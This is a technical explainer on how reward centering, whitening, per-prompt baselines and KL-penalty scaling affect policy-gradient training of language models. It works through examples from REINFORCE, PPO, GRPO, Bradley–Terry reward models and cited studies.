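# Reward centering, whitening and per-prompt baselines in policy-gradient training of language models

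## How a reward score becomes a gradient update

Reward centering, whitening and per-prompt baselines adjust the scores that a language model's responses receive during reinforcement learning, before the training code uses those scores to update the model. Centering subtracts a mean, whitening divides by a standard deviation, and a baseline is any number subtracted from a response's reward, which can differ between prompts. Each adjustment takes a line or two of code, and the code looks much the same for all of them, but some only make training less noisy while others change what the model learns.

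Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, has learned to follow instructions by training on example answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes using it to move a model toward responses that people prefer and to improve the model on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

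### The training loop

Each training step starts with prompts from a dataset. The model generates one or more responses to each prompt by random sampling, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. A scorer gives each response a numerical reward. The training code shifts this reward, and may also scale it, to get the response's advantage. An optimizer then changes the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next step uses new responses from the updated model.

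The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The model generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The G responses to one prompt in a training step form a group, and all the responses in that step form the batch.

Rewards come from either a reward model or a checker. A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI preferences between responses, and it gives each response a single number. A checker produces a verifiable reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), for instance, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 1 to a response with the correct final answer and 0 to any other. Both kinds of scorer usually score a response only once. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI and human feedback, the reward model scores the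 finished response, and every token before the last has reward 0.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to such text. A checker does not have this limitation, so Liu and colleagues set β to zero, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now do the same.

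### The REINFORCE gradient and the baseline

Leave the penalty aside for a moment. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, J = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the dataset and y from the policy. For one prompt this is the sum over all possible responses of π(y|x)R(x, y). Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of the sum is Σ R(x, y)∇π(y|x). Nobody can enumerate all responses, but since ∇π = π∇log π, the same sum is an average over responses that the policy itself samples:

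∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)]

The vector ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable, and the reward R sets how far to move along it. Averaging R∇log π(y|x) over a few sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, meaning that the estimates average to the true gradient over many repetitions.

The rule goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who called it REINFORCE. The name is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the characteristic eligibility is ∇log π, and the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline b. In present notation the gradient with a baseline is

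∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

and R − b is the simplest form of the advantage. Subtracting b changes nothing on average, provided b does not depend on the sampled response. For a fixed prompt:

E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)

= b Σ ∇π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ π(y|x)

= b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 for any parameters, so weighting every response's gradient by the same b adds nothing to the expected update. The first line requires that b can be moved outside the sum over responses. It may still depend on the prompt, on earlier training steps, or on the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) gives the corresponding result for several prompts with several responses each, provided the baseline is independent of the reward it is subtracted from. The average reward of the other responses in the group meets this condition, but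 the plain group average does not, because it includes the response's own reward. Using the plain average only scales the expected gradient by a constant factor.

### One prompt with rewards 0 and 1, then 10 and 11

A prompt with only two possible responses shows why people shift rewards even though the shift has no effect on the average. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the correct response, and p is the probability of that response. Williams showed that ∇log π is then y − p, where y is 1 for the correct response and 0 for the wrong one. Suppose also that p = 0.5 and we sample one response.

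| Rewards (wrong / correct) | Baseline | Update if wrong | Update if correct | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | none | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 10 / 11 | none | −5 | +5.5 | 0.25 | 27.5625 |
| 10 / 11 | 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The expected gradient is 0.25 in every row. Adding ten to both rewards multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by 441, so it takes an average over 441 responses to get an estimate as steady as one response gave before. The variance of the rewards is 0.25 in all three rows. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not that of the rewards.

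In the second row, a wrong response earns 10, and the update makes it more probable. The update toward the better response is only slightly larger, so training makes progress only through the difference between the two. Williams described the result as a biased random walk, with some probability of settling permanently on the inferior output. Any baseline between the two rewards removes that danger in this example, because either update then makes the better response more probable.

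The baseline with the least variance is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its response's gradient. Williams pointed out that this quantity differs from the expected reward and is harder to estimate. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected reward for the prompt as the minimum-variance baseline, which is not true in general. For the two-response prompt with rewards 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)², which is zero at b = 1 − p, whereas the expected reward is p. These are equal only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, subtracting the expected reward gives a variance of 0.0576, compared with 0.0009 with no baseline, because the rare wrong response has a much longer gradient (0.9 against 0.1).

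The mean is still a reasonable baseline. It equals the best baseline when the length of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, and results from a one-parameter model may not hold for a model with billions of parameters. Williams cited simulations by Dayan from 1990 in which the variance-minimizing baseline converged only slightly faster than the mean.

How much variance matters for language models is also open to dispute. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that fine-tuning starts from such a good policy that large, noisy updates are much less of a threat than in other reinforcement learning. The paper varies a setting that trades bias in the advantage for variance, and the version with no added bias and the most variance reached the highest reward. This is evidence against accepting bias to reduce variance, but it doesn't count against an independent baseline, which adds no bias.

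### Scaling by one constant, by prompt, or by the sample

The three-line proof has no equivalent for dividing the advantage. The effect of dividing depends on how the divisor is computed. Williams's theorem helps here because it covers the multiplier as well as the baseline. The learning rate may depend on the parameters and on time, but not on the input or the sampled output. If it is also the same for every parameter, the average update is exactly that rate times the gradient.

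One fixed constant for all prompts meets both conditions. Multiplying every advantage by c has the same effect, under plain gradient ascent, as multiplying the learning rate by c. The direction of the average update stays the same. With a KL penalty outside the scaled reward there is a side effect, since

c E[R] − β KL = c (E[R] − (β/c) KL)

so doubling the rewards is the same as halving β and doubling the learning rate. When the code subtracts the penalty from the reward first and scales the total afterwards, both parts change together and the balance holds. Lambert notes that both placements are in use: traditional policy-gradient methods put the penalty in the reward, and GRPO, a method described below, puts it in the loss.

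The usual optimizers partly cancel a global scaling of the gradient. Adam, the most common family, keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and moves each parameter by an amount proportional to m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient becomes c times larger, m and √v both grow by a factor of c, and the ratio barely changes. The cancellation is incomplete when the scale changes during training, because the two averages adjust at different rates, and when ε is not negligible compared with √v. Adam also does not restore the balance between the scaled reward term and a KL term that was not scaled.

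A multiplier c(x) that differs by prompt breaks the condition on the input. The gradient for each prompt still points in the right direction, but the sum over prompts now climbs the weighted objective E[c(x)J(x)], where J(x) is the expected reward on prompt x and c(x) is a fixed weight. Because prompts share parameters, the weights can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the gradient on one parameter is +2 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B. With equal weights the average is +0.5 and the parameter rises. If B has three times the weight of A, with the same responses and rewards, the average becomes (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 and the parameter falls. Adam cannot undo this because it receives the gradient already summed over prompts.

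The remaining case is a scale computed from the same responses whose advantages it divides. Such a scale is random, and it tends to be large in steps with an unusual reward. Suppose three of four responses to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1. Subtracting the group mean gives the good response an advantage of 0.75, and dividing by the group's standard deviation (0.433) makes it 1.73. If the good response scored 10 instead, its centered advantage would be 7.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, so the result would still be 1.73 and the update would not reflect the tenfold increase in reward. Williams's proof requires moving the rate outside the sum over outputs, which is impossible here because the rate varies with the outputs. The average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, so even on a single prompt the expected update need not be a multiple of the true gradient.

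The group standard deviation is computed separately for each prompt, from the same rewards it is used to scale. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the older reinforcement learning practice of normalizing across the whole batch, which applies one number to all prompts in a step. That number also comes from the sampled rewards, but in a large batch any single response has little influence on it, so it behaves much like a global constant that drifts from step to step.

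### PPO and GRPO

Most of the methods in later use build on proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which takes several gradient steps on each batch because generating responses takes a lot of compute. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) found that doing this with the plain gradient often led to destructively large updates. PPO therefore tracks the probability ratio ρ, the probability of an action (for a language model, a token) under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the advantage and ε here is a clipping width, typically 0.2. At that width, a token's gradient is zero once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative. On seven simulated robotics tasks,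 with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. For the baseline, PPO trains a value function, a network that predicts the future reward from each point in the response. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1 and the update is the REINFORCE update with that baseline. Once some ratios have passed the clipping limits, the sign of the advantage determines which tokens stop contributing to the gradient, so shifting the rewards can then change the average update as well as its noise.

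Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the ratio and the clipping but replaces the value function with group statistics. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation.

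## The per-prompt offset that pairwise reward training leaves free

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Each comparison provides information about the difference between the two scores but not about their common level. A reward model can therefore score every response to one prompt near 5 and every response to another near −5, even if the responses are equally good. Training code that compares scores across prompts then treats this gap as a difference in quality.

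### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ depend on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive this formula from an assumption about annotators. Each annotator judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. Training then minimizes the negative log-probability of the preferences that annotators gave:

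L = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Now add to every score a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so r(x, y) and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) have the same loss on every pair, where c(x) is the per-prompt offset. For example, scores of 6 for the preferred response and 4 for the other give a loss of 0.127, and so do scores of −4 and −6. The two reward functions also rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, so they have the same pairwise accuracy and the same top-ranked response.

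Chatbot rankings use the same model with far fewer free constants. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Chains of comparisons connect all the chatbots, so only one constant, common to all of them, is free. A typical preference dataset compares N responses in N/2 separate pairs, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. Sun and colleagues argue for also asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would connect the prompts and leave one free constant for the whole dataset.

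The pairwise loss does not constrain the per-prompt offset, but one network scores all prompts with the same parameters, so the offset after training depends on the model's pretraining, its initial parameters and what it learned from similar text. The offset may or may not be informative, because the loss does not train it to be.

### Ratings determine the offset

Some reward models learn from ratings of single responses instead, by minimizing the squared error (r(x, y) − h(x, y))², where h is the human rating. For a group of rated responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts. Write e for the error r − h on one response, and put a bar over a symbol for its average over the group:

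average of (r − h)² = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt leaves the within-prompt part of the squared error unchanged and changes the mean part to (r̄ + c − h̄)², where r̄ is the mean score before the shift and h̄ is the mean rating. This is smallest when the shifted mean score equals the mean rating. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and scores of 6 and 4, the difference between the scores is already right, but the mean squared error is 4 and reaches 0 only when the model lowers both scores by 2. Verifiable rewards have no free offset either, though easier prompts still have higher average rewards.

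In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much the mean part of the loss matters. They trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on rated responses to 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version used the full loss, one shuffled the mean ratings among prompts, and one dropped the mean part. They trained each version with five random seeds. They then pooled all responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected using the full loss had a mean rating 0.118 higher than those selected without the mean part, and 0.111 higher than those selected with shuffled means.

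The model without the mean part ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. Supervising the mean helps when filtering a dataset across prompts, but it didn't help within-prompt comparisons, which are all a policy update needs once the code removes each prompt's own level.

### How much scores differ between prompts

*Poolwise* also measures the fraction of variance in scores that lies between prompts. A fraction of 0 means responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, while a fraction near 1 means almost all of the variance comes from the prompt.

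On the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a successor dataset with two responses per prompt, the six main reward models had shares from 0.34 to 0.64. The human ratings had a share of −0.01, which is zero within the margin of error. On 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, eighteen released scorers had shares from 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. Part of the HelpSteer gap comes from disagreement among raters, because random rating errors add variance within each prompt. Correcting for this raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable raters are assumed to be. The same correction does not explain the gap on HelpSteer2, because the human share there is about zero before correction.

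The results don't support attributing all of this to the Bradley–Terry loss. On HelpSteer2, the three models trained on pairwise preferences had shares of 0.45, 0.53 and 0.64, and the three trained on ratings had 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57. A regression loss determines the offset on training prompts but evidently lets it vary considerably on new ones. The clustering also survived when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, so much of it must come from the responses themselves, since those written for the same prompt share a topic and a style.

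At least some of the offset is unrelated to response quality. When the single-turn prompts of HelpSteer2 were split at the median length, all the released reward models gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the halves.

Yet some of the offset is useful. On HelpSteer, a prompt's mean score correlated with its mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Subtracting the mean score of twelve separately generated responses to each prompt before again keeping the top 30% made the selected responses less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss had left the offsets free. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had concluded from the invariance of the loss that scores should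 not be compared across prompts. The loss does allow offsets that reverse the comparison between any two prompts, but the advice looks too strong for filtering data with an actual reward model.

### Noise in the policy update

In reinforcement learning the offset has no effect on the goal. The expected reward splits as

E[r(x, y) + c(x)] = E[r(x, y)] + E[c(x)]

and since the prompts come from the dataset, the policy has no influence on the second term. It can't earn more by moving to prompts with a high offset. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because it doesn't involve c(x). This makes the offset quite unlike an error that varies with the response, such as too high a score for long answers, which the policy can learn to exploit.

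Conversations are a possible exception, because the prompt for a later turn includes the model's own earlier responses. If training credits an early response with the scores of later turns, the policy does affect c(x) and could learn to steer toward histories with a high offset. *Poolwise* shows how strongly the history affects scores. Cutting everything before the last user turn moved the score of the final response by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models scored.

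In single-turn training, the offset matters because it adds noise to the gradient estimate. For example, suppose a batch has two prompts with two responses each. Prompt A's responses score 6 and 4, and prompt B's score −4 and −6. The batch mean is 0, and whitening divides by the batch standard deviation, 5.10.

| Response | Score | Whitened over the batch | Minus the prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
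| A, better | 6 | +1.18 | +1 |
| A, worse | 4 | +0.78 | −1 |
| B, better | −4 | −0.78 | +1 |
| B, worse | −6 | −1.18 | −1 |

With batch whitening, this step makes both responses to A more probable and both responses to B less probable, even the better response to B. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward instead gives the two prompts identical advantages, and the better response to each prompt always becomes more probable.

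The damage in the middle column averages out over many steps. For example, if A is the two-response prompt of the previous section, again with p = 0.5, then ∇log π is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse. With the batch mean and standard deviation fixed at 0 and 5.10, two randomly drawn responses to A give an update of +1.18 if both are the better response, +0.20 if there is one of each, and −0.78 if both are the worse. These outcomes have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average update is +0.20. With A's expected score of 5 as the baseline and the same divisor, every draw gives +0.20. The batch mean therefore gives the same average update, but it moves the policy in the wrong direction on a quarter of the draws.

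This example is much more extreme than real scores, because 96% of its variance lies between prompts. The shares measured on HelpSteer2 give a rough idea of the size of the problem if prompt levels and differences within prompts are both normally distributed. At a share of 0.34, about 20% of responses would get an advantage with the opposite sign from the one they would have relative to their own prompt's mean. At a share of 0.64, about 30% would.

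### Whether a value function absorbs the offset

PPO's learned value function V is already a baseline that depends on the prompt. In the simplest case the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x), so adding an offset c(x) to the reward leaves the advantage unchanged if V(x) also rises by exactly c(x). But Wu and colleagues point out that V starts from the same initial parameters whether the reward is r or r + c. They prove that PPO is therefore not invariant to the offset, so the same batch of responses can produce different updates under the two rewards.

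The theorem covers a value function with a given starting point, not a fully trained one. In time V learns the offset on prompts it has seen, but it has to predict the level of a new prompt. The nearest evidence on how well it can do this comes from *Poolwise*, which fitted simple linear predictors of each prompt's mean score and tested them on other prompts. Predictors that used a sentence embedding explained 7% to 31% of the variance, and those that used the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter language model explained 11% to 40%. These figures are pessimistic for PPO, because the predictors had only about 500 prompts to learn from and each mean came from only two responses. A value function trained on many thousands of prompts should do better, though nothing here suggests that it would explain all the variance.

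Errors in V can bias the policy gradient. PPO commonly computes each token's advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which has a setting λ between 0 and 1. Suppose V is too low by c at every point of a response. The errors cancel between neighboring tokens, so c enters only at the last token, where the final reward arrives. GAE passes it back to earlier tokens with a weight of λ^k for the token k places before the last. At λ = 1, every token's advantage rises by the full c, which acts like a change of baseline and adds no bias.

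At λ = 0.95, a token 20 places before the end gets 0.36c and the last token gets the full c. The amount depends on how many tokens follow, which the policy controls, so a positive shortfall favors ending the response soon and a negative one favors continuing. This biases the expected update, which is another reason to use λ = 1, the unbiased setting that reached the highest reward in *Back to Basics*.

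### Penalizing the sum of a pair's scores

One remedy is to determine the offset while training the reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores. Written as a loss to minimize, this is

L = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

with a small positive weight η. For scores of 6 and 4 and η = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 10² = 1, several times the pairwise loss of 0.127. Lowering both scores by 5 removes the penalty and leaves their difference at 2, so the scores settle at +1 and −1. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, offers the same penalty as an option called `center_rewards_coefficient`.

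Eisenstein and colleagues were concerned with combining reward models, not with noisy policy updates. They scored each response with an ensemble of five reward models and took, for example, the median or the minimum of the five scores. If each model has its own offset for a prompt, taking the minimum just selects the model with the lowest offset. Reward models trained on labels for single responses did not need the penalty.

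The penalty avoids side effects only if each prompt has a single pair. If a prompt has three responses and each is compared with the other two, the two scores in every pair can sum to zero only if all three scores are zero. The penalty then works against the ranking and shrinks the differences between scores. It also centers scores over the training pairs, whereas reinforcement learning needs them centered over the current policy's responses, often to prompts that the reward model has never seen.

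Few later studies have tested the penalty. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default configuration. Pairwise accuracy, the usual metric for reward models, doesn't depend on the offset, so it couldn't show the benefit for which Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the penalty.

*Poolwise* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to give the preferred response in each pair a 1 and the other a 0, which makes the target mean 0.5 for every prompt. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, the model's between-prompt share was 0.13, compared with 0.49 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs with the size of the rating gap added to its loss. Centering the training targets therefore seems to remove most, but not all, of the offset on new prompts. It may also reduce accuracy. On HelpSteer, the model with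 0/1 targets ordered 62.9% of pairs correctly and the Bradley–Terry model 66.8%, though the change of loss could also explain the difference.

### Subtracting the scores of reference responses

The offset also cancels if the code subtracts the score of another response to the same prompt. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled k responses to each training prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They then used the contrastive reward

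r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ r(x, y_j), with the sum over the k reference responses y_j

Subtracting the mean reward of the reference responses from the reward of the response under training cancels c(x), because both terms contain it. The reference responses don't depend on the response under training, so subtracting their mean reward doesn't change the expected gradient.

Shen and colleagues also argue that the method reduces the weight of prompts that are very hard or on which the reward model is unreliable. But their theorem is about the average contrastive reward on a prompt, and subtracting a fixed number per prompt changes that average without changing which policy maximizes it. Any advantage must therefore come from less noise, from the way PPO's clipping and value function respond to shifted rewards, or from a change of scale.

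In their experiments, Shen and colleagues stopped dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, which had slowed learning. They instead multiplied the contrastive reward by the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward. This makes the reward's scale depend on the offset that the contrastive reward had removed. If the means are 2 and 0.5, the multiplier is 4. Adding 10 to every raw score raises it to 24 without changing any preference. If the raw mean is negative and the contrastive mean is positive, the multiplier is negative and reverses every preference.

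With Llama 7B as the base model and five reference responses, the method did better than PPO. On 100 prompts for summarizing Reddit posts, it had 28 percentage points more wins than losses in a mix of GPT-4 and human judgments, with a standard error of about 9 points. On a safety dataset the margin was 6 points. A separate reward model scored its responses higher than PPO's in 74.0% of cases for summaries, 54.4% for dialogue and 51.8% for safety. With Mistral 7B, it scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.88 for PPO. The gains are modest except on summaries, and they can't be attributed to the subtraction alone because the scale also changed.

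In the human-assisted comparisons, the margin over PPO for summaries grew from 3 points with one reference response to 15 with three and 28 with five. One reference may be too few to reduce the variance of the advantages. Subtracting the mean score of k references removes the between-prompt variance but adds 1/k of the within-prompt variance, assuming that reference responses vary in score as much as the policy's own. The variance is therefore lower than with a single mean for the whole batch only if the between-prompt share exceeds 1/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for one reference and 0.17 for five, and the shares of the released reward models are well above 0.17. When the separate reward model was used for the comparison, however, the win rate for summaries was about the same with three references (81.0%) as with five (80.0%).

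In *Removing Prompt-Template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Wang and colleagues learn an offset during training and subtract it before the policy update, according to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

### Updates from reward differences

Pairwise PPO removes the offset by building the update from differences. Start from the REINFORCE gradient for one prompt, use the expected reward as the baseline, and write that expectation as an average over a second, independent response. Averaging the result with its mirror image, in which the two responses trade places, gives

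∇J = ½ E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ∇(log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x))]

The policy becomes more likely to produce the better response and less likely to produce the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their scores. In the two-prompt example, the difference is 2 for both A and B, so the update is scaled by the same amount for both prompts.

Wu and colleagues multiply in the probability ratios of both responses when they take several gradient steps on one batch, and they clip the ratios either separately or jointly. They tested this method, pairwise PPO, on summarization with a 6-billion-parameter policy and on dialogue with 1-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred its responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and to the starting model's in 69.3%. The closest competing method was an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses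 only differences between responses to the same prompt. DPO reached a slightly higher reward but moved further from the reference model, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of pairwise PPO in 45.4% of comparisons.

The 57.0% doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, because Pairwise PPO also drops the value function and GAE and treats the response as a single action instead of a sequence of tokens. A cleaner test would train PPO twice from the same starting point, once with reward r and once with r + c, and compare the two runs.

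At the first gradient step on a batch, the pairwise update is ordinary REINFORCE with two responses per prompt, where the baseline for each response is the other's reward. Methods that sample larger groups and subtract the group mean, such as GRPO, remove the offset in the same way.

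## Normalizing and whitening scores across prompts

PPO for language models usually samples one response per prompt, so there is no group mean to subtract. Developers instead shift and scale the scores using statistics pooled over many prompts. This doesn't remove the differences between per-prompt offsets, but it gives the scores a predictable mean and scale. A predictable scale is useful because it determines the effect of fixed hyperparameters such as the KL weight β.

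The code applies these adjustments in a fixed order. It can first normalize the reward model's scores, using either constants set before training or statistics it updates during training. It then subtracts the KL penalty token by token and can whiten the resulting per-token rewards. After computing the advantages, it can whiten those too. Subtracting a mean is harmless at most of these steps, but subtracting it from per-token rewards changes what the policy learns.

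### Constants computed before training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter model with the normalized score

r̂(x, y) = (r(x, y) − m₀)/s₀

where m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores on responses from the initial language model. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time with a newly randomized output layer, and the normalization kept every version on the same scale. The constants also make the scores easy to read. An average of 1.5 later in training means that the policy's responses score 1.5 of the original standard deviations above the initial model's.

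In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) only shifted the scores, so that human-written reference summaries had a mean score of 0. A good reason to leave the scale alone is that, under the pairwise loss, a gap of 1 between two scores predicts odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Rescaling the scores would change these predicted odds, while adding the same constant to every score does not.

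Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced this work with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and their reward models were consistent with that description. Across four random seeds, the mean score on the validation data varied with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.4, depending on model size. The spread of the scores varied much less, by 0.08 to 0.21.

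Huang and colleagues put the shift into the bias of the reward model's output layer. Their value function starts as a copy of the reward model, so it inherits the shift. If all scores and initial value predictions move by the same amount, the advantages don't change. This initialization avoids the mismatch in Wu and colleagues' theorem, where the value function starts at the same level regardless of the reward's offset.

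The level of the scores does matter when the code assigns some outputs a fixed score. The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end marker, so Huang and colleagues give a summary without that marker a reward of −1. This penalizes unfinished summaries only if finished ones score above −1. In two published samples, summaries from the 1-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4 and −4.0 under the largest reward model, so leaving summaries like these unfinished would raise their score.

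### Statistics updated during training

As the policy changes, its scores drift away from the constants. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes the usual alternative, which standardizes the B scores in the current batch:

r̂ᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, with m = (1/B) Σ rᵢ and s² = Σ (rᵢ − m)²/(B − 1)

The printed formula squares each score before subtracting the mean, which is evidently a misprint. The mean and the standard deviation s are both noisy in a small batch. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of s is about 1/√(2B), where B is the number of responses in the batch. This is 3% for 512 responses and 12.5% for 32.

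A running average reduces this noise. After each batch the code moves its stored values a small fraction a of the way toward the new ones:

m ← m + a(m_batch − m)

s² ← s² + a(s²_batch − s²)

Other code pools every score since the start of training, so the standard deviation also reflects the change in mean score as the policy improves. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each half of a run, but their mean is 0 in the first half and 3 in the second. The standard deviation over the whole run is then √(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8.

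Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, also clip the normalized score:

r̂ = clip((r − m)/s, −δ, δ)

Clipping changes scores much more than shifting or scaling does, because it makes all scores beyond the same bound equal. At δ = 0.3, one of the settings used, about 76% of scores lie outside the bounds if they are normally distributed, so most responses get exactly +0.3 or −0.3.

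Clipping also lets the per-prompt offset change the training objective, whereas without clipping the offset only adds noise. In the two-prompt batch from the previous section, prompt A's scores of 6 and 4 became 1.18 and 0.78 after whitening. Clipping with δ = 0.3 turns both into 0.3, and both of B's scores into −0.3. The better response to each prompt then gets the same score as the worse one, and no baseline applied later can restore the difference. Zheng and colleagues recommend loose clipping bounds.

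### The balance with the KL penalty

The code next subtracts the KL penalty, so the scale of the scores determines how much the penalty matters. Write K for log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and suppose the code divides the scores by a standard deviation of 4 and uses β = 0.05:

r/4 − 0.05 K = ¼ (r − 0.2 K)

This objective is the same as using raw scores with β = 0.2, apart from an overall factor of ¼ that acts like a change of learning rate. In general, dividing by s gives the penalty an effective weight of sβ in units of the raw score. Subtracting a mean from the final score does not change the balance between score and penalty.

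A running standard deviation therefore changes the effective β during training even though the configured value stays the same. If s falls from 4 to 2, the effective weight in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This changes the optimal policy substantially, because the policy that maximizes the average of r − βK has probabilities proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). At a weight of 0.2, one extra point of raw score multiplies a response's relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. At 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Actual training stops well short of either optimum, but the penalty now restrains the policy much less.

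This drift can weaken or strengthen the penalty. If the policy narrows and its responses become more alike, the standard deviation of each batch tends to fall, which weakens the penalty. In the example above, pooling the whole history raised s from 1 to 1.8, which made the penalty 80% heavier.

Fixed constants avoid the problem, and so does adjusting β on purpose. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the initial model. For some experiments they therefore used a controller:

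β ← β(1 + 0.1e), with e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

This changes β by at most 2% per update. The controller responds to the measured divergence, so it would also compensate for a slow drift in s.

In *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models, Meta says it whitened reward scores to improve stability and to balance them against the KL penalty. The scores came from a safety model and a helpfulness model, and each was a number q between 0 and 1. Meta first took the logit, log(q/(1 − q)), which undoes the sigmoid at the end of the reward model and spreads out scores near 0 and 1. The gap between 0.98 and 0.99 becomes 0.70, while the gap between 0.50 and 0.51 becomes 0.04. Meta then whitened the result and subtracted the KL penalty, with β = 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. The explanation is sound, but the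 report doesn't compare the results with those from unwhitened scores.

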